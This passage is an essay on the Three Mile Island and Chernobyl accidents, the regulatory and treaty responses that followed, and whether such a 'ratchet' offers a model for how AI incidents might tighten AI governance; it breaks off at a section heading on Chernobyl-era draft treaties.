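# Nuclear Accidents as a Model for the Gradual Tightening of AI Governance

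## Reactors, regulators and regulatory ratchets

The three best-known accidents in civilian nuclear power are Three Mile Island (Pennsylvania, 1979), Chernobyl (Soviet Ukraine, 1986) and Fukushima Daiichi (Japan, 2011). Stricter safety rules followed each accident, and new international commitments followed Chernobyl and Fukushima. National governments and private companies nevertheless kept control of reactors.

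Some writers on AI governance draw on this history to predict that AI will produce warning shots, meaning events that do limited harm but reveal the possibility of much greater harm. They expect governments to tighten control after each one. The opposite forecast is that the public and officials will get used to bad news. Judging between the two requires some knowledge of how reactors fail, who has the authority to respond, and how a regulatory ratchet differs from a series of unrelated reforms.

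### How a reactor makes heat, and how it melts

*What is Nuclear Energy?* (2021), an explainer from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes how a power reactor uses nuclear fission to boil water. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus splits into two smaller ones and releases heat, radiation and two or three more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Water carries the heat away from the fuel, and the resulting steam spins a turbine. Operators control the reaction with rods of neutron-absorbing material. When all the rods drop into the core, the chain reaction stops almost at once.

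A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and release energy as they decay. Engineers call this decay heat. The Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a text from a US Department of Energy handbook, gives the usual figures as roughly 7 percent of the reactor's earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day. For a reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat, that means 70 megawatts, then 20, then 10. In a large plant, 1 percent is still 30 megawatts, as the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) points out. After the first day the decline slows, so the heat remains significant for weeks and even months. Some form of cooling has to keep running after the reactor has stopped, because decay heat can't be switched off.

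If cooling fails, the water around the fuel boils away, exposing the top of the core. Steam removes heat less well than liquid water, so the exposed fuel rods get hotter. At around 1,200°C the cladding, the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel, begins to react with the steam. The reaction damages the tubes and produces hydrogen, which can explode. At around 2,900°C the uranium fuel melts. Damaged cladding lets some radioactive material escape into the cooling water. Melted fuel can release far more, and a large enough molten mass can burn through the steel vessel that holds it.

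Containment is the set of barriers between this material and the outside world. *How Nuclear Reactors Work*, by EPRI, a research organization of the US utilities, lists three: the cladding, the pressure vessel, and a large building, commonly of thick reinforced concrete. The building matters most to people nearby once the first two barriers have failed. At Three Mile Island, it kept in nearly all the radioactivity from a wrecked core. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable building.

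Because of decay heat, a reactor that has shut down correctly still depends on its pumps, valves, backup power, instruments and operators to stay safe. A regulator can write a rule about any of these after it fails. (Chernobyl fits this pattern less well because it began with a power surge, not a loss of cooling.) After an accident, investigators can usually name parts and procedures that need to change, which gives governments something definite to do while the accident is still in the news.

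### Who regulates

Each country licenses its own reactors. In *Nuclear Licensing*, Lochbaum (2014) explains that for every US reactor operating at the time, the company had first applied for a permit to build the plant and later, as construction finished, for a license to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) originally handled licensing and was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, a survey of what the industry took from its accidents, Blandford and May (2012) treat a strong regulator, independent of the companies it licenses, as necessary but not sufficient for safety. They note that several countries have had trouble keeping their regulators independent.

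The operator, the company or state body that holds the license, has prime responsibility for safety. The regulator sets requirements, inspects, and can order a shutdown, but it does not run the plant. Operators also inspect one another through associations they founded after accidents: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States after Three Mile Island, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after Chernobyl. This is peer review, and the reviewers usually have no power to compel changes. INPO keeps its ratings of individual plants private. Blandford and May think this balances candor and openness well, but they doubt that it will extend easily across borders.

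The IAEA, a UN-linked body founded in 1957, sets and promotes international safety standards and leads review missions to member states. Its standards bind its own operations and the projects it assists, but not states in general. A government that wants them to have legal force must put them into national law. The agency does not license power reactors and cannot close one. It has always had firmer legal powers against the diversion of nuclear material to weapons than against reactor accidents, because its better-known inspections, which check for diversion, rest on separate agreements that oblige states to admit inspectors.

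### The event scale

The nuclear industry has a common scale for comparing accidents, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990. According to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, each step up represents an event about ten times more severe. The examples below come from the IAEA's 2008 leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, except for Fukushima, whose rating comes from the Hong Kong Observatory's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

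| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Russia, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979; Windscale, UK, 1957 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | Breach of operating limits |

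An event can be assigned its level for harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a plant, or failure of the layered precautions that engineers call defense in depth. Three Mile Island is rated 5 because of the damage to its core, and Chernobyl is rated 7 because of the radioactive material it released. On this scale, that two-level gap represents a roughly hundredfold difference in severity. The two Level 7 accidents may still differ in severity, because 7 is the highest level.

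INES has limits that matter for any argument about warning shots. States rate their own events voluntarily, and the IAEA advises against using the ratings to compare the safety of countries. Near misses also get low ratings. In the IAEA leaflet, a near accident at a power plant "with no safety provisions remaining" is a Level 3, however bad the accident would have been. Because the scale measures what went wrong, it can miss the importance of a warning shot, which lies mostly in what it reveals about the next event.

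### Three tests of a ratchet

A ratchet turns one way and locks against turning back. Describing a history of regulation as a ratchet implies three claims about it, any of which could be false.

The first is increment, which means that an accident adds rules. The accident must have caused the new rules, or at least brought them forward or made them stricter. Timing alone isn't enough, because regulators also write rules in years without accidents.

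The second condition is persistence. The rules have to last, in practice as well as on paper, after the public has moved on and the companies that pay for them have had time to lobby. If the rules lapse, regulation is better described as a pendulum than as a ratchet.

The third test, accumulation, is the most demanding. It requires the rules adopted after an accident to build on earlier ones by extending them, closing their gaps or using the institutions they created. WANO would count, because its founders modeled it on INPO. A new rule on an unrelated subject would make the rulebook longer without showing that the response to one accident had helped shape the response to the next.

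### What nuclear engineers meant by "ratcheting"

The nuclear industry was using the word, with a narrower meaning, well before any of the three accidents. Muntzing (1973), the AEC's director of regulation, reported in an internal paper, *Regulatory Program for Minimizing and Controlling Ratcheting*, that the industry had coined it for the process of changing requirements. The AEC's staff applied new requirements to plants still awaiting review, which Muntzing called a "forefit", and, where they thought safety demanded it, to plants that had already passed, which he called a "backfit". A company that had not yet drawn up its design could adapt to a change with little trouble, but one about to load fuel might have to tear out finished work.

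Muntzing did not deny the complaint, but he thought there were good reasons for the process. The industry had little more than fifteen years of experience. To save time, the staff had often granted construction permits on the basis of conceptual designs, then found problems when the details arrived. Test data were thin, so regulators wanted wider safety margins than applicants thought reasonable. The two-step license made this worse. Taylor, Ford and Reinschmidt (2010) observe in *The impact of regulatory licensing processes on US civilian nuclear power plant projects* that a plant under construction had to meet all current requirements before receiving its operating license, so the requirements could keep changing throughout construction.

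Regulators applied much of the pressure outside formal rules. In the mid-1980s the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, found that NRC staff would ask during a license review whether a plant needed some extra safety measure. Utilities usually installed it, because waiting for a formal answer cost more than the equipment. The staff had not analyzed whether individual backfits like these would substantially improve safety.

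The best-known version of the complaint is in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, a chapter of the physicist Bernard Cohen's book *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). Cohen compared the NRC's requirements to a ratchet wrench, which moves back and forth but only tightens the bolt: "Regulations were only tightened, never loosened." He used a separate term, "regulatory turbulence", for changes made during construction, when crews sometimes had to chip out concrete they had already poured. Cohen blamed ratcheting for a fourfold rise in the cost of a plant and thought the cause was purely political.

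That last judgment is hard to reconcile with Muntzing's account, which gives technical reasons for at least some of the changes. Regulators could also consider loosening requirements. *Regulatory Requirements Review Committee* (Muntzing, 1974) announced a standing committee to examine significant new requirements and changes that would give "significant relief" from old ones. This does not prove that anyone got relief, and Cohen may well have been right about what happened in practice.

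Both accounts show that American requirements were rising before the Three Mile Island accident, so crediting it with the whole of the later rise overstates the effect of accidents. Muntzing was writing more than five years before it. Cohen traced the tightening to public concern in the early 1970s, said that the accident accelerated it, and estimated that improvements drawn directly from the accident's lessons added only a few percent to costs. The two meanings of "regulatory ratchet" soon merged, as when the trade-press article *Regulatory ratchet clicks, nukes are abandoned* used the phrase for construction rules that the NRC issued after Three Mile Island. Here "ratchet" means the pattern that the three tests describe, and the engineers' grievance counts as evidence only where an accident prompted the new requirement.

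### Why an accident might change policy, and why it might not

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events. These are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and the public learns of the event at about the same time as officials do. When officials know about a problem first, they can manage how it becomes public. Officials lose that advantage in a focusing event, and groups that have failed for years to get a hearing suddenly get one.

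An issue can get the government's attention without leading to a law. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), explained why by describing three streams that run mostly independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think government should fix. The solution stream consists of proposals that specialists have been working on, often for years and often for a different problem. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and the strength of organized interests. Policy changes when the three meet. Kingdon called this the opening of a policy window, and it usually takes a determined advocate to join the streams before the window closes.

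An accident acts directly on the problem stream and perhaps on the public mood, but it does not supply a workable proposal. After Chernobyl, the IAEA could draft treaties within months because it already had the engineers, the lawyers and the Soviet Union as a member. On Kingdon's account, an equally bad accident in a field without such a body might produce considerable alarm but little else.

Both theories are about how change starts, so they are much more relevant to increment than to persistence. In Blandford and May's survey, operators more often adopted lessons that also made a plant run more efficiently, such as standardized procedures, than those that required immediate spending to guard against an uncertain disaster, such as better flood defenses. Blandford and May also found that all three major accidents had precursors, often at a different plant or in a different country. These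 observations come from a handful of cases rather than a count, but they suggest that near misses make poor focusing events and that lessons spread poorly to people who did not experience the scare themselves.

The rival prediction to the ratchet is desensitization, a weakening of concern or response as similar events recur. People could simply become used to such events. They could also reason, with some plausibility, that if several alarming events have all ended short of catastrophe, the safeguards may work. After Three Mile Island, defenders of the industry could correctly point out that the containment had held.

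The two predictions are hard to tell apart. If each event in a series is worse than the last, the response may grow even while people become less sensitive. A fair test would compare responses to events of similar severity, but of the three accidents only Chernobyl and Fukushima share an INES level, and they happened twenty-five years apart under very different governments. Both predictions can also be true, since a rule may stay in force long after most people have forgotten why it exists.

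### Three different outcomes

"Tighter governance" can mean at least three things. The first is stricter rules, where the same owners run the same facilities under the same national regulator but must meet more requirements. The second is international oversight, where outsiders gain some right to receive information, ask questions or inspect. This can range from as little as discussing written reports to compulsory inspection. The third is pooled ownership, where an international body owns or operates the dangerous facilities instead of a state or a company. The United States proposed this kind of arrangement for atomic energy in 1946 but could not get agreement.

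Stricter rules, oversight and pooled ownership differ in kind as well as degree. Stricter rules raise an operator's expenses and limit its design choices, and oversight requires a government to give up some secrecy. Pooled ownership takes away the asset itself, along with any profit, prestige or military value it carries. The three reactor accidents led to many new rules and some oversight, but not to international ownership of any reactors. A forecast that AI incidents will lead to a jointly owned international laboratory therefore needs support other than the number of safety rules written since 1979.

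## Case history: Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for three months when it failed. It stood on an island in the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, beside a slightly older reactor. General Public Utilities, a private utility group, owned both reactors, and the manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox had designed them. Other companies ran very similar plants, which is a large part of why the accident mattered to the rest of the industry.

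### What happened on March 28, 1979

The plant was a pressurized water reactor, a type with two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit runs through the core under high pressure, so it gets very hot without boiling. In the steam generators, it heats the water in the secondary circuit, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, keeps the primary circuit at the right pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high.

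The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* places the start at about 4 a.m., when a mechanical or electrical fault stopped the main pumps that fed the steam generators. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, but decay heat kept warming the primary circuit, which could no longer get rid of it. Pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have. Backup feedwater pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed, and the operators took eight minutes to notice.

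By then a worse problem had developed. The relief valve had stuck open instead of closing when the pressure dropped again, and cooling water was escaping through it. A light in the control room wrongly indicated that the valve was shut, because it showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close.

The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer. But steam forming in the primary circuit pushed water up into the pressurizer, so that gauge read high while the reactor was emptying. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were replacing the lost water, but the operators cut the flow back because they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely. Without its cushion of steam, they would lose control of the pressure. When the main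 coolant pumps began to vibrate, the operators turned those off too. Each decision was defensible given what the panel showed, but together they let the water boil away from the top of the core.

Shortly after 6:20 a.m. the staff closed a second valve behind the stuck one, ending a leak that had lasted more than two hours. They did not restore steady cooling until the evening. About half the core had melted, though nobody knew it at the time. Engineers first got a camera into the vessel in 1982, and crews removed its lid in 1984. The main inquiries and most of the new requirements therefore date from a time when experts thought the damage was much less severe.

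The release was small. The NRC puts the average dose to the roughly two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, against 6 for a chest X-ray and 100 to 125 a year from natural background in that part of Pennsylvania. Anyone standing at the site boundary throughout would have received less than 100. The alarm was much larger than the dose. On March 30, after a garbled report of a radiation release, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and something like 140,000 people went. (Many had *The China Syndrome* in mind, a film about a reactor cover-up that had opened twelve days before the accident.)

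### A warning eighteen months earlier

On September 24, 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, in Ohio. The pressurizer level rose there too, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The Davis-Besse operators were luckier because their reactor was running at 9 percent of full power, so it had little decay heat to remove, and somebody closed the second valve after about twenty minutes. The plant suffered no serious damage.

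Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated the earlier event. Early in 1978, an engineer at the company warned colleagues in a memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core. He wanted the company to tell its customers not to cut the flow of emergency cooling water in such a case. Another department raised a technical objection, nobody settled it, and the company had still not sent the advice when Unit 2 failed. The NRC did not alert other operators either.

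Davis-Besse was the clearest of several precedents. The presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island counted nine earlier occasions when the valve had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants, while Blandford and May count eleven. The industry had this information, but nobody was responsible for passing it on. The Davis-Besse near miss happened at 9 percent power, with no release and no news coverage, so nobody outside the company and the NRC had a reason to ask about it.

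### Kemeny and Rogovin

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979. The NRC set up its own inquiry under Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, who reported in January 1980.

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. It held many people responsible besides the operators on duty. In Blandford and May's summary, many utility executives had treated reactors as interchangeable with coal plants, monitoring output and leaving the difficult daily work to others. Plant staff fell short of professional standards, and companies treated learning from one another's mishaps as a side activity. The commission also blamed the regulations. One of its members, the Berkeley engineer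 Thomas Pigford, thought the huge effort of complying with NRC requirements had encouraged a complacent belief that compliance guaranteed safety.

Rogovin's group objected to treating operator error as a major explanation. It pointed to inadequate training, poor procedures, misleading instruments, a badly designed control room and a lack of diagnostic skill throughout the site's management. Blandford and May reply that some of the operators' actions clearly contributed, whatever their causes. That seems right, but Rogovin's emphasis was more useful to a regulator because it implied changes to training and instruments at every plant in the country, while blaming the operators would have justified little more than replacing them.

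The Kemeny Commission recommended a single administrator in place of the NRC's five commissioners, remote sites for new plants, government-accredited training institutions, approved emergency plans before any new operating license was granted, and heavy penalties for companies that failed to report safety information. It also asked for clear criteria for revoking licenses. It did not propose taking reactors away from the companies that owned them.

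### From findings to requirements

The NRC acted before either report came out. Its inspection office sent the first bulletins to operating plants within days of the accident and issued nine between April 1 and July 26, according to NRC records. In September, the NRC (1979) wrote to every company running a reactor, adopting most of an internal task force's recommendations for 20 licensing requirements and three new rules, to be completed in two stages over 16 months. Companies had 30 days to commit in writing.

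Many of the items addressed something that had gone wrong in March. Each shift was to have a technical advisor with engineering training who could work out what was happening in an accident and would also study operating experience. Plants were to install instruments to track pressure, water level and hydrogen inside the containment, and a remotely operated vent to release gas trapped in the cooling system. The NRC's outside advisory committee on reactor safety agreed with nearly all of this but thought the schedule was too tight. The NRC put off two rules on controlling hydrogen, a subject that became important again at Fukushima.

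NRC staff then gathered everything the inquiries had suggested into one Action Plan, published in 1980 as NUREG-0660. The requirements are in NUREG-0737, *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1980), which contains only the items the commissioners had approved, with deadlines and technical explanations. Counting reforms from NUREG-0660 therefore overstates what companies had to do.

Operators at Three Mile Island had trained on a Babcock & Wilcox simulator that could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure, the combination that misled them. After the accident, every licensee had to have a simulator facility and train its operators to diagnose malfunctions and recover from them, according to the NRC's ten-year review, *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989). The agency also raised the pass mark on its operator examinations. Companies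 had to check their control-room instruments and layouts against what a crew would need in an accident, and add a display that gathered the vital readings in one place. A supplement to NUREG-0737, the NRC's *Clarification of TMI action plan requirements. Requirements for emergency response capability*, set out these control-room reviews and displays in more detail.

Of the new requirements, emergency planning was the most expensive for one company, the owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island. From 1980 a reactor could get an operating license only if workable emergency plans existed for the surrounding area, which in practice required help from state and local governments. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no plan could evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part. Shoreham's owner gave up the finished reactor in 1989 without ever having run it commercially.

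The government softened or declined other recommendations. The NRC kept its five commissioners, although Carter gave the chairman more power in 1980. The Kemeny Commission had asked for government accreditation of training, but the industry accredited its own programs under NRC monitoring. The Kemeny Commission had also wanted supplies of potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, for the public as well as for workers. After ten years, the NRC reported that every licensee kept such drugs on site for emergency workers. That report is the agency's assessment of its own record, so it is more reliable as a list of what the NRC did than as evidence that plants had become safer.

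### How INPO works

INPO began overseeing much of the management of plants, which the NRC had traditionally left to the companies. The utilities planned it within weeks of the accident, opened it in Atlanta in December 1979 and have paid for it ever since. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had served under Hyman Rickover, the founder of the US nuclear navy. The civilian industry envied the nuclear navy's safety record.

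INPO's central activity is the plant evaluation. Roughly every two years, a team of fifteen or more people, some on loan from other utilities, spends about two weeks at a plant watching people work. The team reviews its findings with the plant's managers and then with the company's chief executive, who is accountable for them. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Blandford and May think INPO is effective partly because it deals separately with workers, managers and senior executives, so a problem on the shop floor is likely to reach the people above.

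The fullest account is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. He describes a yearly meeting where INPO's president shows the industry's chief executives the latest grades, company by company. Everyone whose opinion matters professionally to a utility executive sees the list, and Rees's informants say the embarrassment of a low grade is a powerful motive to fix a plant.

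Money reinforces the embarrassment. General Public Utilities had about $300 million of property insurance for a cleanup that cost about $1 billion, and it came close to bankruptcy. Utilities afterward expanded the mutual companies through which they insure one another's plants, which gave each of them a direct financial interest in how well the others were run. Blandford and May report that insurers use INPO's ratings to set premiums and that financial firms use them in judging utility stocks. (If so, the ratings travel further than the closed meeting implies.)

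Companies submitted to INPO's oversight mainly because they were, in the words of Rees's title, "hostages of each other". After 1979, executives believed that one more serious accident, even at the worst-run plant in the country, could finish the whole industry. They also expected the NRC to regulate management more closely if the industry did not do so itself. A third, underappreciated reason is that most utilities were then regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a company lost little by showing another utility's engineers how it worked. Anyone proposing an INPO for AI has to ask whether these conditions hold in the AI industry.

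Rees does not present INPO as self-sufficient. His most telling case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose management INPO had criticized for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then took his criticism to the company's board, and its top executives were gone within about a year. Peer pressure removed them, but only after the NRC had closed the plant. It is hard to say how much INPO would have achieved in a country with a weak regulator.

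### How much was already on the way

The American reactor boom had already collapsed before the accident, which is blamed or credited for ending it. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and they eventually canceled every reactor ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, and borrowing had become expensive. The accident made a revival less likely and probably hastened some cancellations.

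The other is the growth of the rulebook, which Muntzing was already defending in 1973. It grew further after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on March 22, 1975. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the foam sealing around electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those for the emergency cooling of one reactor. Operators used a pump meant for another purpose to keep that reactor's core covered with water. The NRC issued new fire guidelines in 1976, reviewed plants against them, and turned the main points into a binding rule in 1980.

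Readers could easily mistake the rule for a result of the accident, both because of that date and because the NRC lists fire protection among the major changes since Three Mile Island. Several other items on the list also have earlier origins.

| Change | Before March 1979 | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection | Guidelines and plant reviews after Browns Ferry | Binding rule in 1980, mostly the result of the fire |
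| Resident inspectors | Program authorized in 1977 | At least two at every plant |
| Emergency planning | Federal task force proposed planning zones in 1978 | Workable local plans became a condition of a license |
| Risk assessment | Major federal study in 1975 | Wider use to find weak points in plants |
| Operator training | Simulators with limited accident scenarios | Simulator access and diagnostic training for every licensee |
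| Control-room design | No general review of operators' needs | Review of existing plants, plus safety displays |
| Shared experience | Event reports that few people analyzed | INPO and an NRC program to study them |

For the items in the first four rows, someone had worked out what to do before the accident, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The 1975 risk study had even identified small leaks and operator mistakes as important dangers, but regulators had given most of their attention to large pipe breaks. The accident made the response on these items faster and firmer, though for fire protection it may have made very little difference.

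The last three rows are better evidence for the increment test. Before 1979, American regulators concentrated on hardware. The accident turned their attention to the people running it, and it is hard to find another event in those years that would have done so. INPO is the strongest case because the utilities had operated reactors for two decades without creating anything like it.

Most of these changes lasted. The simulators, resident inspectors, planning requirements and INPO were still in place decades afterward, although the NRC later restricted its own power to order backfits. The evidence for accumulation is weaker at this stage. The resident inspector program extended something that already existed, but the commission's complaint about complacent rule-following led to many more rules.

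### Why there was no treaty

Little radiation escaped, and its measurable effects were close to the plant, so no foreign government had contaminated farmland to complain about or a reason to demand earlier notice. Foreign engineers could also dismiss the accident as an American problem. Blandford and May describe the usual reactions to an accident abroad: our reactors have a different design, we run them differently, or we already understand the problem.

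The remedies for Three Mile Island did not require a treaty. A country can retrain its operators and rebuild its control rooms without other countries' agreement, and the Kemeny Commission addressed its recommendations to American institutions. Other governments drew their own conclusions, and Sweden held a referendum on the future of nuclear power in March 1980. The NRC shared more of its safety work with foreign regulators, and in 1982 the IAEA began sending teams to review plant operations in countries that invited them.

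In the mid-1980s the IAEA published guidelines on how states should warn and assist one another after a radioactive release that could cross borders. The guidelines were voluntary, so the Soviet government had no legal duty to follow them when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, in April 1986.

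## Case history: Chernobyl

The Chernobyl plant stood about 20 kilometers south of the border with Belarus and had four reactors of a Soviet design called the RBMK. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* notes that the Soviet Union exported its other main reactor type but built RBMKs only on its own territory. Foreign engineers therefore had little published information about the design when Unit 4 exploded on April 26, 1986.

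### How a safety test destroyed the reactor

In most power reactors, the water that cools the fuel also slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. If that water boils away, the chain reaction dies down. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and the water affects the reaction mainly by absorbing some of them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, after the voids, or bubbles, in the water. Other effects outweighed it at full power but not below roughly 20 percent of full power, where a rise in power produced more steam, which raised the power again.

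If the plant lost its outside electricity supply, the diesel generators would take a little while to start. Engineers wanted to test whether a turbine could drive the cooling pumps in the meantime as it spun down. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the staff had tried this a year earlier, but the turbine's output had dropped too fast. Electrical specialists wrote the new test procedure, and because everyone regarded it as an electrical matter, the people responsible for reactor safety gave it little attention.

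The crew began lowering the power on April 25, but the grid controller still needed electricity, so the reactor ran at half power for about eleven hours. Running at reduced power let xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, build up in the core. Full power was 3,200 megawatts of heat, and the test called for at least 700. After midnight the output fell to 30, and the operators could raise it only to 200, even after pulling nearly all the control rods out of the core.

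At 1:23 a.m. the operators cut the steam to the turbine. The pumps it was driving slowed, and more of the water in the core boiled. Within a minute somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button, which probably made matters much worse. Each control rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When the rod was fully out, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed the water aside, and because graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, but Soviet specialists calculated that the power reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds.

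The steam lifted a cover plate weighing at least 1,000 tonnes and tore open every fuel channel. The designers had built the enclosure around the core to cope with two channels breaking at once. The graphite caught fire, and heavy radioactive releases continued for about nine days. The first international account, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), reports 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency workers and 135,000 people evacuated.

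### From operator error to safety culture

That report is usually called INSAG-1, after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA. INSAG wrote it in a week, based on what Soviet specialists had just told a large meeting in Vienna. INSAG-1 blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", combined with reactor features that amplified them. In 1987 a Soviet court took a similar view and sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and the deputy who had supervised the test to ten years each.

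INSAG had warned that a report produced so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail. Six years later its revised report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, withdrew several of the charges. The Soviet experts had said that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. The operators had disconnected the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's approval. They had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped, but the procedures required this at low power. Given the flaw in the rods, a shutdown at that moment might have destroyed the reactor anyway.

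The operators did break one important rule, which set a minimum for the amount of control-rod absorption left in the core. They thought the rule was meant to keep power even across the core and did not know that it also limited the void coefficient. The computer that calculated the amount was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

The rod flaw is the most damaging part of the revised account because Soviet designers already knew about it. It was discovered in 1983 at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none. Nobody mentioned this in Vienna in 1986. Analysts abroad identified the problem independently, after some of them found that steam alone could not easily explain so violent a surge and looked for a further cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

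INSAG-7 put more weight than before on the reactor's design, and on a regulator that had approved the RBMK even though it broke many Soviet requirements, and that could not resist pressure for production. The report still criticizes the operators, most harshly for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It leaves the final trigger uncertain, since a pump failure or a burst tube could have set off much the same accident. A critic writing in Nuclear Engineering International also rejected its account of the cooling water.

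INSAG called the wider failing a lack of safety culture. Roughly, an organization has a safety culture if its people, from senior managers down, put safety ahead of output even when no inspector is watching. INSAG-1 used the phrase in its advice on running plants, and by 1992 the group was applying it to the designers, builders and regulators too. The idea has been influential, but it is hard to think of a serious accident in any organization that it could not be used to explain. The findings about the rods and the regulator are easier to check and act on.

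In his foreword to INSAG-7, IAEA director general Hans Blix wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, including better operator training and the systematic study of operating experience. Whatever tightening followed in the United States after 1979 had little effect in the Soviet Union, where the next major accident happened.

### Five months to two treaties

The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. On April 28 workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected unusually high radiation that had not come from their own reactors. Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet media carried a statement of a few sentences.

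On May 5 the leaders of the main Western economies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. On May 9 Blix was in Moscow, where the Soviet government offered to share information about the accident. On May 14 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system in a televised speech. On May 21 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that directs the agency's work, commissioned a technical review of the accident and two draft treaties.

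Experts from 62 states worked on the drafts in Vienna from July 21 to August 15. The technical review, with more than 500 participants, followed on August 25–29. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both treaties on September 26, five months to the day after the explosion. The notification treaty took effect on October 27 and the assistance treaty the following February. (Each needed the consent of only three states to come into force, so these dates are weaker evidence of enthusiasm than they look.)

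The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law edition) applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The government concerned must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. It must then supply the information it has on the cause, the size and makeup of the release, the weather, and the steps it is taking to protect people. The duty covers any reactor "wherever located", including military reactors.

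The duty to notify depends on the government's own judgment that the release could matter abroad. The treaty sets no radiation threshold for this judgment and provides for no inspections or penalties. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Modeling pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source, and no government acknowledged an accident. Because the treaty sets no threshold, a government could argue that it did not apply to levels this low.

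Nuclear weapons are the other large omission. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the American delegate had instructions until the day before the final meeting to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one. The compromise was a separate article under which states "may" give notice of other accidents. The Soviet, British, Chinese and American delegates indicated that their governments would do so. Iran and Sweden accepted the arrangement but expressed regret. Italy reserved its position, objecting that a government could delay notice until it was sure its accident was serious for another country.

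Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), any member state may ask for help, but is not required to, whether or not the accident began on its territory. The others must promptly decide and say whether they can help, but they may refuse. They must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could make available. The rest of the convention mostly covers who commands a foreign team, who pays for it, and who is liable if it causes damage.

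### The drafts in the drawer

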